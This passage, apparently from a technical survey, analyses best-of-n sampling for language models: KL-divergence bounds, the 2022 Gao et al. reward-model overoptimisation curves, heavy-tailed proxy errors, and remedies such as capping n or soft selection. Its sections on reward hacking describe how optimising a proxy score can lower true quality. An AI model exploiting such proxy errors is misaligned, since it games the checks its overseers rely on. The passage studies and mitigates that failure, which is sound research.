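| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 4.26 | 49.3 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | n − 1 − ln n | 6.70 | 94.4 |

*Total variation* is the largest change that selection can make to the probability of any event. For best-of-100, the event whose probability changes most is a rank above about 0.955, which rises from 4.5% for a single draw to 99% for the winner. Total variation can't exceed 1, and the Hellinger distance in the table can't exceed 2, so neither distinguishes well between large searches.

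The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the base distribution. Its square root is (n−1)/√(2n−1), which an earlier section gave as the limit on how many standard deviations the best of n can gain when the variance is finite. The two are equal because they come from the same integral.

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence greatly. The last row averages over the base distribution instead of the winners, so it depends heavily on candidates that selection nearly eliminates. A best-of-100 search makes a median candidate about 6 × 10^27 times rarer. This barely affects the KL divergence in the usual direction, because such candidates almost never win.

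*Rényi divergences* are a family with an adjustable order α. For best-of-n the bound is

(1/(α−1))·ln(n^α/(α(n−1) + 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL bound. As α grows without limit, it approaches ln n, the logarithm of the density-ratio cap. Raising α moves smoothly from measuring the average shift to measuring the worst case, and for best-of-n the two limits differ by at most one nat.

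### Softer selection

Some researchers use *soft best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(β·score). When β is small, the scores barely affect the choice, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), by Aminian and colleagues, bounds its divergence for scores between 0 and R:

ln(n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−βR)))

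As β grows, this approaches ln n, which is nearly one nat above the bound for ordinary best-of-n. It also depends on the scores only through their range, so it is the same whether high scores are common or rare.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, estimate the divergence as ln n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If three candidates have selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats and the estimate is 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30 nats. Averaged over many batches, the estimate is at least as high as the true divergence, and it is less than ln 2 (about 0.69) nats above the value that the true divergence approaches as n grows. The paper's numerical search suggests that this excess may never be more than about 0.15 nats.

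They tested this on a model with eight possible outputs, few enough to compute the divergence exactly. The divergence was small when the high scores went to outputs that were already common, and much larger when they went to rare ones. The new estimate followed the exact value closely in both cases, while the older bound didn't change.

The estimate is less useful for ordinary best-of-n. When there are no ties, one candidate in each batch gets all the selection probability, so the entropy is zero and the estimate is always ln n.

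## How much score a given divergence can buy (from 2022)

Two methods can move a language model equally far from where it started and reach very different scores. Researchers therefore plot score against KL divergence to see how much each nat raises the score. The usual reference point is the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who measured this curve for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

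### The 2022 experiment

Having people judge enough answers to trace such curves would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. In each best-of-n search, a proxy selected an answer and the gold model scored it. The answers came from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that responded to written instructions. Gold scores had a variance of 1, and unselected answers averaged 0.

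Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the winner's average gold score R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink and then reverse. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but it is the distance at the peak.) For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 draws. By 60,000 draws, the score would have fallen to 0.66.

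The researchers chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran searches up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen, since many curves with two free parameters would fit the results up to 6 nats.

Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion parameters gave better answers before selection and a smaller gain from it. The peak came at almost the same divergence for both generators.

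These curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of ten answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 draws, the winner was an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. At 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, the highest gold score in the series.

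### Reinforcement learning spends more

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and far more before the score began to fall. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's model, and the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

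The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy score instead of divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same rise in gold score, but it eventually reached a higher gold peak. The researchers therefore warned against using divergence to compare methods, though it still gives clean trends within a single method.

They also tried penalising divergence during training. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

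### Why the square root appears

Suppose scores are normal with standard deviation σ, and selection shifts the whole distribution up by z standard deviations without changing its shape. A candidate that was x standard deviations above the old mean becomes exp(zx − z²/2) times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio is zx − z²/2. After the shift x averages z, so the KL divergence is z² − z²/2 = z²/2. A shift of one standard deviation costs half a nat, and a shift of three costs 4.5. Conversely, a divergence of D nats pays for a shift of

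σ√(2D)

No other distribution that diverges from the original by D nats has a higher average score. To prove this, let r be the density ratio, s the score measured from its original mean, G the gain in the average score, and λ any positive number.

1. Over the selected distribution, λs − ln r averages λG − D.
2. The same quantity is the logarithm of e^(λs)/r. By Jensen's inequality, its average is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(λs)/r.
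3. Dividing by r undoes the selection, so the average of e^(λs)/r is at most the average of e^(λs) under the base distribution. For normal scores this is exp(λ²σ²/2).

So λG − D is at most λ²σ²/2, which means G ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2D)/σ, which gives G ≤ σ√(2D).

The earlier proof that a_n ≤ √(2 ln n) ended with the same minimisation, but with ln n in place of D. When n is large, the divergence of best-of-n search is almost one nat below ln n, so the new bound is tighter. At n = 100, the new bound is 2.69 standard deviations, compared with 3.03 for the earlier one.

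Only the third step uses the normal distribution, and it needs only an upper limit on the average of e^(λs). Mroueh therefore extends the ceiling to all *sub-Gaussian* scores, those for which this average is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Here σ describes the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. Any bounded score is sub-Gaussian, with σ equal to half its range. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, a best-of-2 search has a divergence of 0.13 nats and raises the pass rate by 25 percentage points, compared with a ceiling of 25.6 points at that divergence.

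Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed this ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on the tails of the base distribution. It also applies to the 2022 experiment, where the gold scores had a variance of 1. If those scores were normal, α could not have exceeded √2, or about 1.41, even with a perfect proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small divergences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but kept the formula because the alternatives extrapolated worse.

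### What best-of-n gets for its nats

For normally distributed scores, the exact values of a_n show how close best-of-n comes to the ceiling. The table's last column shows how much less divergence a plain shift would need than best-of-n to reach the same average score.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling √(2D) | Best-of-n, a_n | Share of the ceiling | Nats above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
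| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 92% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 93% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 94% | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.06 | 4.86 | 96% | 0.99 |

As n grows, the share of the ceiling that best-of-n reaches slowly approaches 100%, but the number of wasted nats keeps growing, roughly as half of ln ln n. Best-of-n therefore becomes optimal in large searches when measured by the ratio, but not when measured by the difference.

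For any score, the distribution with the highest average score at a given divergence comes from multiplying each outcome's probability by e^(λ·score) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This *tilting* produces the plain shift when scores are normal. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tilted distribution is the only optimum, and that any method with nearly the same average score as the optimum at the same divergence must produce nearly the same distribution. Reinforcement learning with a limit on divergence aims at this optimum, so in theory it can't do worse than best-of-n. In practice, training often misses the optimum, and best-of-n often gets more score per nat.

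Best-of-n is exactly optimal if the score equals a maximum minus an exponential variable. The logarithm of its density ratio is ln n + (n−1)·ln u, a straight line in ln u, where u is the rank. Tilting, which gives the optimum, makes the logarithm of the density ratio a straight line in the score. The two agree if the score is itself a straight line in ln u, as it is here. For example, if exam candidates fall short of a maximum of 100 marks by an exponentially distributed amount averaging 10 marks, the best of n falls short by 10/n on average, and no other distribution with the same divergence does better. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that for continuous scores this is the only case of exact agreement. In a discrete version with 100 equally likely outputs scored in this way, the winners of a best-of-10 search differ from the optimum by only about 0.000016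 nats.

### Long answers

Yang and colleagues also analyze long outputs, assuming that a model draws every token (a word or part of a word) independently from one fixed distribution and that an answer's score is the sum of bounded scores for its tokens. They prove that if the answer has m tokens and n = e^(mδ), where δ is a fixed number of nats per token, then the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

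The theorem's condition on n is severe, because n must grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 500-token answer would need e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21. A search of 1,000 draws on the same answer reaches only about 0.014 nats per token. The theorem also divides the gap by the length, so a total gap of half a nat shrinks to zero in the limit. For searches of ordinary size, the table above is a better guide, because a sum of many independent token scores is close to normal.

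In real language models, each token depends on the earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves the same limit when each step depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text, provided the score is still a sum of local terms. A judgement such as whether a proof is correct isn't a sum of this kind.

Best-of-n selection makes the winning answer's tokens dependent on each other, even when the model draws them independently. Yang and colleagues give an example with two tokens and n = 2. The highest-scoring token fills any given position in 33.4% of winning answers. It would fill both positions in 11.2% of them if the positions were independent, but it does so in only 7.8%. Selection depends on the total score, so an answer with one high-scoring token can win without a second.

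They also compared best-of-n directly with the optimum for randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The match may be so close partly because they defined the score as the logarithm of a randomly generated probability. The logarithm of a uniform random number is the negative of an exponential variable, which is the form that makes best-of-n optimal.

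### Heavier tails

Best-of-n gets a smaller share of the maximum gain when the score has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Tilting an exponential score with mean 1 gives an exponential with a larger mean M, at a divergence of M − 1 − ln M nats. At the divergence of a best-of-100 search, tilting raises the average by 5.5, the maximum possible, while best-of-100 raises it by 4.2, or 76% of that. For such scores, Mroueh gives an upper bound with an extra term proportional to the divergence D, so in large searches the score can grow in proportion to D instead of its square root.

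For a Pareto score, a limit on divergence puts no ceiling on the average score. When α = 3, a single draw exceeds a million with probability 10^(−18). A rule that picks from that region 1% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, has a divergence of at most 0.01 × ln(10^18), or 0.41 nats, and raises the average score from 1.5 to about 15,000. A best-of-3 search has a slightly larger divergence, 0.43 nats, but raises the average only to 2.0. Best-of-n can't imitate the first rule because it never makes an outcome more than n times as likely. So a limit on KL divergence does little to restrain an optimiser when scores have a heavy tail, though best-of-n is still limited by that factor of n.

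### Buying win rate instead of score

The shape of the tail doesn't matter if the aim is to beat a fresh draw as often as possible, because the win rate depends only on ranks. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the highest possible win rate for each divergence, and best-of-n comes very close to it. Beirami and colleagues note that this result assumes the model gives every individual answer a tiny probability.

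Tilting the uniform distribution of ranks gives the exact optimum. The table's last column is for a searcher who draws candidates until one passes a fixed threshold.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Best possible | Threshold search at the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.91% | 90.95% | 87.7% |
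| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The threshold search does worse on this measure but takes fewer draws. It needs only about four draws on average to match the divergence of best-of-10, and about 37 to match best-of-100. With an average of ten draws, it wins 95% of the time. The ranking reverses only because this comparison limits the number of draws instead of the divergence. A threshold search is a quantilizer, so it also does better when the density ratio is limited, but best-of-n does better when the average shift is limited.

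Two methods can have nearly equal win rates but different output distributions. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has three outputs, from worst to best, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The best of four draws wins 71.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the optimum at the same divergence. But best-of-4 returns the worst output in 0.8% of searches, compared with about 4% for the optimum, so someone who cares mainly about avoiding that output would prefer best-of-4.

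Ties lower both the win rate and the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, at the same true divergence, best-of-n never gives a model with ties a higher win rate than a continuous model.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* also checks whether selection changes other features of the answers, using a model trained to imitate the winners of best-of-8 searches on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. The model reached a high win rate with little change in the length of its answers, while other training methods changed the length more to reach comparable win rates.

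### Selecting part by part

Everything so far assumes that the searcher must take or leave a whole candidate. Suppose instead that a score is the sum of k independent normal parts of equal size, and that the searcher can keep the best of n for each part separately. If the total has a standard deviation of 1, each part has a standard deviation of 1/√k. Each part gains a_n/√k, so the total gains

√k·a_n

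The divergences of independent parts add, so the total is k times that of a single best-of-n search. The ceiling σ√(2D) also rises by a factor of √k. Selecting by parts therefore reaches the same share of the ceiling as a single search, 93% at n = 100. Its advantage is that the same number of draws produces a much larger divergence, though the score for a given divergence is no higher.

*The power of selection* applies this to genetics. A human egg or sperm cell carries 23 chromosomes. Assembling a cell from the best-scoring copy of each chromosome among n cells would raise its genetic score √23, or about 4.8, times as much as picking the best whole cell. With 100 cells, the gain would be 12.0 standard deviations instead of 2.5. Reaching the same average by picking whole cells would take more than 10^32 of them. These figures treat the chromosomes as equal, but their lengths differ by a factor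 of up to five, which reduces the gain somewhat. The figures also describe the measured genetic score, which accounts for only part of the variation in a trait.

For unequal parts, the multiplier is the sum of the square roots of their shares of the variance. If one part has two thirds of the variance and the other has one third, choosing the best of 100 for each gives 3.50 standard deviations, compared with 3.55 for an equal split. If the searcher can select only one part and the other is random, the gain is a_n times the square root of the selected part's share. Selecting a part with a tenth of the variance therefore gives about 32% of the full gain.

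The √k rule also requires each part to be roughly normal. *The power of selection* discusses a score made of 1,024 fair coin flips, whose maximum is 32 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the best of ten flips for every coin gives 31.9 standard deviations. The √k rule would predict 49, because it assumes that each part can keep improving.

### Block-by-block decoding

In block-by-block decoding, a method due to Mudgal and colleagues, a language model writes n versions of the next block of text, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total divergence is at most the average number of blocks times (ln n − (n−1)/n). They report that this method generally reaches a trade-off between score and divergence similar to that of choosing among whole responses, with an n about ten times smaller.

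Suppose a 200-token answer has ten blocks, and the search keeps the best of four versions of each. The divergence is at most 6.4 nats, the same as for a best-of-1,575 search over whole answers. If the blocks' contributions to the score were independent and normal with equal variance, the gain would be √10 × 1.03 = 3.26 standard deviations. The whole-answer search would gain 3.37 but generate almost 400 times as much text.

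Chromosomes from different cells must fit together, but each new block of text continues from the blocks already chosen, so the answer stays coherent. The difficulty is scoring an unfinished answer. Mudgal and colleagues argue that a partial answer's score should predict the final score of the whole. If the score instead rewards an opening that reads well but leads to a dead end, block-by-block selection will keep that opening, whereas a search over whole answers would score each one only after it was finished.

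### Requirements that multiply

In a June 2021 post in LessWrong's *Selection Effects* collection, John Wentworth argued that selection can achieve only limited quality when a searcher wants many things at once. Half of all people have above-median mathematical skill, so requiring it takes one bit of selection. If skills are independent, only one person in 2^k is above the median in all k of them. Testing everyone on Earth provides only about 33 bits. Finding someone in the top 1/32 for each of five independent skills would take 25 bits, or about 34 million candidates per success. Wentworth proposed training people instead, because each additional independent skill adds to the training time but multiplies the number of candidates needed.

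The square-root law gives the same result for scores that vary continuously. Raising m independent normal scores by z standard deviations each requires a divergence of m·z²/2 nats. The most efficient way to do this is to select on their sum, which must rise by z√m of its own standard deviations. Raising ten scores by one standard deviation each takes about 760 draws, and raising 20 scores takes about 150,000. Because the divergence grows with the square of z, small gains require comparatively little. *The power of selection* calculates that selection strong enough to raise one score by ten standard deviations could instead raise it by nine and raise 19 others by one each.

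Selecting for each skill separately avoids the explosion in the number of interviews if different people can supply the different skills. Finding one specialist in the top 1/32 for each of the five skills takes about 160 interviews, an average of 32 per specialist. This doesn't help if the task needs one person with all five skills, which was the case Wentworth was concerned about.

Some readers objected that skills are correlated. Wentworth replied that one could first select for general ability, and that the remaining differences would be roughly independent, so the number of candidates needed would still grow exponentially with the number of skills. This underestimates the effect of a shared factor. Suppose each skill is the sum of a shared normal factor and an equally variable normal part of its own, which gives any two skills a correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median in all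 k skills only if the shared factor is large enough to offset the lowest of the k separate parts. By symmetry, this has probability 1/(k+1). One person in 21 is therefore above the median in all 20 skills, compared with about one in a million if the skills were independent. With a weaker shared factor, the number of candidates needed rises faster, but still only as a power of k, because people with enough general ability are above the median in nearly every skill.

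## When the score is only a proxy for what is wanted (from 2022)

A hiring committee wants a good colleague but ranks applicants by interview mark. The mark is a *proxy score*, and how well the person would do the job is the *true quality*. Best-of-n search maximises only the proxy. In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose with n at first and then fell, a pattern that researchers call *reward hacking* or overoptimisation. Whether an imperfect proxy has this effect depends on what kind of errors it makes.

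### Independent normal noise

Suppose the proxy score S is the true quality V plus noise X, where V and X are independent and normal with mean 0. Let k be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true quality:

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The covariance of V − kS with S is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so selecting on S leaves the average of V − kS at zero. The winner's true quality therefore averages exactly k times its proxy score for any n.

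If V and X both have variance 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2 and k is 1/2. The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws then has an average proxy score of 3.24 × √2 = 4.58, of which 2.29 is true quality and 2.29 is luck. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

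If the score measured quality perfectly, the best of 1,000 would average 3.24. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that no way of choosing among the candidates can beat this average. With the noise here, searching 1,000 candidates works about as well as searching 56 with a perfect measure. More noise increases the proxy's gain and reduces the true gain. If the noise had variance 9, the proxy would rise by 10.2 and true quality by only 1.0.

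But true quality never falls in this model, because it is a fixed positive share of a gain that keeps growing. *Whether or Where?* extends this result to any independent noise whose density has a concave logarithm, including normal noise and Laplace noise, which has exponential tails on both sides. A decline requires either noise with a heavier tail or errors that depend on quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors

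Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can cancel the whole benefit of selection. As the threshold for the proxy score rises, the average true quality of the candidates above it returns to the base level. The result has four conditions:

1. The error is independent of true quality.
2. True quality has a finite mean.
3. The error is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
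4. The tail of true quality is lighter than the tail of the error by a factor that grows somewhat faster than the threshold.

The third condition matters most. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. One error exceeds 10 with probability 1/1,000, but two independent errors both exceed 5 with probability only 1/15,625. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a single huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. With normal variables, two moderately large values are much more likely than one huge one, so a very high score is evidence of both high quality and a lucky error.

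The theorem is about thresholds, but it also applies to best-of-n, because choosing the best of n candidates is equivalent to drawing a top fraction of random size, with mean 2/(n+1), and then picking a candidate at random from that fraction. As n grows, these fractions shrink to zero and the winner's average quality returns to the base level.

For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, a correct answer gets one extra point, and the error in the score follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls off as 1/x³. *Whether or Where?* calculates that accuracy peaks at about 73% with 11 draws, then falls to 66% at 100, 58% at 1,000 and 52% at 100,000. Accuracy would rise to 73% and stay there if the errors were Laplace with scale 1, and would slowly approach 100% if they were normal.

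As an earlier section showed, a limit on KL divergence does not bound the average of a heavy-tailed score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the heavy tail comes from errors, reinforcement learning under such a limit can raise the average proxy score without bound and not improve true quality.

They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. In one test, they used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored only about two points above the average, and the base model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats from the base model and raise the average score by about 0.02. A light-tailed score doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, but it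 makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely.

This leaves the 2022 decline unexplained, since light-tailed independent errors shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality is standard normal and the proxy is exact for most unusual candidates. For candidates within one standard deviation of the average, however, it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Yet among candidates that score above 5, the mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by about 19,000 to one. Under strong selection the average quality tends to 1, when independent errors would have let it grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the mediocre range better candidates still have an advantage.)

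### Correct and incorrect answers as competitors

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, October 2026) analyses the case where every answer is either right or wrong. Correct and incorrect answers have separate distributions of proxy scores. If a fraction p of answers is correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1−p) incorrect ones. The search succeeds when the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

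Suppose the two distributions are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. The best of each group then scores roughly its mean plus √(2 ln n) times its standard deviation. The means matter most when n is small. A second draw changes the success rate only if one draw is correct and the other is wrong, and it helps if the correct one wins more than half of these contests, which happens when μ_c is higher than μ_w. When n is large, the standard deviations decide. This gives four patterns:

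| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the top-scoring candidate comes from the group with the higher mean when n is large. This agrees with the noise model above, where errors have the same spread at every level of quality.

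In the third pattern, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when (σ_w − σ_c)·√(2 ln n) equals μ_c − μ_w. Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving the difference between the standard deviations raises n* to the fourth power, so a small error in estimating them can change n* greatly.

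Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, not the exact optimum. Suppose half of all answers are correct and σ_c is 1. When σ_w is 1.5, accuracy peaks at five draws, close to the n* of 7. When σ_w is 1.25, accuracy peaks at 74% after about 30 draws and has fallen to 63% by n*. Accuracy starts to fall once the winner's score is typically above the level at which an answer is likeliest to be correct. When σ_w is 1.25, that level is 2.8 points above the average wrong answer, but the two maxima don't meet until about 5 points above it. In the paper's own simulations, n* matched the best n well, but that can't hold for every choice of means and spreads.

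Even when correct answers win in the long run, an imperfect score makes progress much slower. With a perfect checker and one correct answer in ten, the failure rate is 0.9^n, or about 1 in 38,000 at 100 draws. With normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls more slowly, roughly as a power of n. If correct and incorrect answers have the same mean score but the correct answers' scores have 1.2 times the spread, going from 100 draws to 1,000 cuts failures by a factor of only about 2.5.

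### Tests on real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Six reward models scored the answers. Across three datasets, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, and wrong answers had the wider spread of scores in 16. About 71% of individual problems met both conditions for an eventual decline.

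Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to 8,192 draws for all four reward models with full published results. One likely reason is that the scores of wrong answers were skewed toward low values in 12 of the 18 combinations. These low scores widen the spread, but the search never selects them.

The researchers also turned n* into a stopping rule that can be used without knowing which answers are correct. After each new draw, a program fits two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other has the wider spread, the program estimates n* and stops after that many draws, but never before 32. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8,192 draws, first on all problems and then on those where accuracy declines.

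| Reward model | All: full search | All: with stopping | Declining: full search | Declining: with stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1 8B (RB2) | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a fifth to a third of the draws with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it is less good at preventing the decline. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the declining problems had peaked at 16.3% with 256 draws, and stopping early kept less than half of that. This is expected, since the rule is meant to stop at n* and accuracy can peak long before that.

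The rule can also do harm if wrong answers have the higher mean, because it then treats them as the correct ones. It may stop just before a long search would have recovered. Only 1.4% of cases were like this, and requiring the two means to differ by at least one point would reduce that to 0.4%. Yano and colleagues caution that the method may not suit open-ended tasks, or scores that don't form two roughly normal groups.

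### True quality as a function of proxy rank

*Whether or Where?*, also from October 2026, avoids assumptions about the shape of the scores. Let g(u) be the average true quality of candidates whose proxy score has rank u. The winner's average true quality is then

∫ g(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

This is the earlier formula for the expected score, with true quality in place of the score. Two proxies with the same g give the same results at every n, even if their scales and tails are very different.

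The gain from one more draw is the integral of u^n·(1−u)·g′(u), where g′ is the slope of g. The new draw moves the winner past rank u only if the first n draws all fell below u, which has probability u^n, and the new one lands above it, which has probability 1−u. The product of these two probabilities is highest at u = n/(n+1). Whether the hundredth draw helps or harms therefore depends mainly on whether quality is rising or falling around rank 0.99.

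The weighting method from an earlier section gives the whole curve up to the size of a batch, but no batch can rule out a decline at larger n. If true quality lies between 0 and 1 and two versions of g differ only in the top millionth of ranks, their curves differ by at most 0.001 at n = 1,000. At n = 10 million, the selected answer almost always comes from that top millionth. A proxy that makes a heavy-tailed error on one answer in a million can therefore look safe in any test of practical size.

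The paper also proves that the curve never has more turning points than g. If g rises to a single peak and then falls, so does the curve, and a searcher can safely stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps. Khalaf and colleagues' stronger result, that the curve has at most one peak or trough for any bounded measure of true quality, is too strong. For example, if quality is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.95 and above 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere, the winner's average quality is 0.75 at four draws, 0.02 at 100 and almost exactly 1 at 100,000. The riddle in the 2022 experiment followed a similar path, with a good answer replaced by a bad one and then by a better one.

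In simulations, the type of error determined whether quality eventually declined, and the proxy's accuracy mostly affected when the decline began. With t-distributed errors of 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between proxy and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality only from 12 draws to 32. Normal errors caused a decline only when low-quality candidates had the larger errors. In the worst such case, a large search did worse than a random pick. In another, the proxy ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time, so good accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not guarantee that quality will hold up in a large search.

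Declines were rare with real reward models. In one experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets, both with and without the question. Of the 16 conditions, the only statistically clear decline came from a reward model called Tulu when given only the answers to the harder problems. It did best at four draws and lost six percentage points by 256. There was no clear decline when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the missing question was not the whole cause.

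The paper also used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. For the reward model Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and was 5.9 points lower at 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from the second draw on, and the worst lost 17 points by 32 draws. The top-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to define the requested function.

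These results are less alarming than the 71% in the previous experiment, but the two are compatible. The 71% is the share of problems where the fitted means and spreads imply an eventual decline, while these results are averages over many problems at no more than 32 or 256 draws.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to cap n. Khalaf and colleagues' program HedgeTune chooses the cap by using answers of known true quality to estimate where the slope of the curve is zero. *Whether or Where?* tested a similar cap on the 65 combinations. It chose the cap on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. It applied a cap only where top-scoring answers were worse than average. Compared with always taking the best of 32, this raised accuracy by 0.9 points overall and by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations.

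Soft best-of-n, which favours high scores more strongly as its setting β grows, did about equally well in the same test when it used ranks as scores, gaining 0.7 points overall and 9.2 in the bad combinations. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains why softening can prevent a decline. If β is fixed and n grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution for that β and then stops changing. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the method's output is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. With β = 5, this bound is 0.37 nats at 100 draws and 0.04 at 1,000. Extra draws then make the output more predictable without pushing it further into the tail.

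In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy and quality in the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection with the best β gave roughly 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested small trained reward models, some trained with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Where ordinary best-of-n declined, soft selection with a well-chosen β stayed near the peak. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, it was best not to select at all.

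Another proposed method draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, and keeps the best. For uniform scores, this comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution. It has only one setting to tune, but true quality still declines if that setting is too high.

Softening reduces the gain in true quality when the proxy's errors are harmless. In the normal model with equal variances, β = 1 limits that gain to 1.0 however many draws the searcher makes, while ordinary best-of-1,000 gains 2.29. The searcher therefore needs some examples of true quality to choose β, just as they would to choose a cap.

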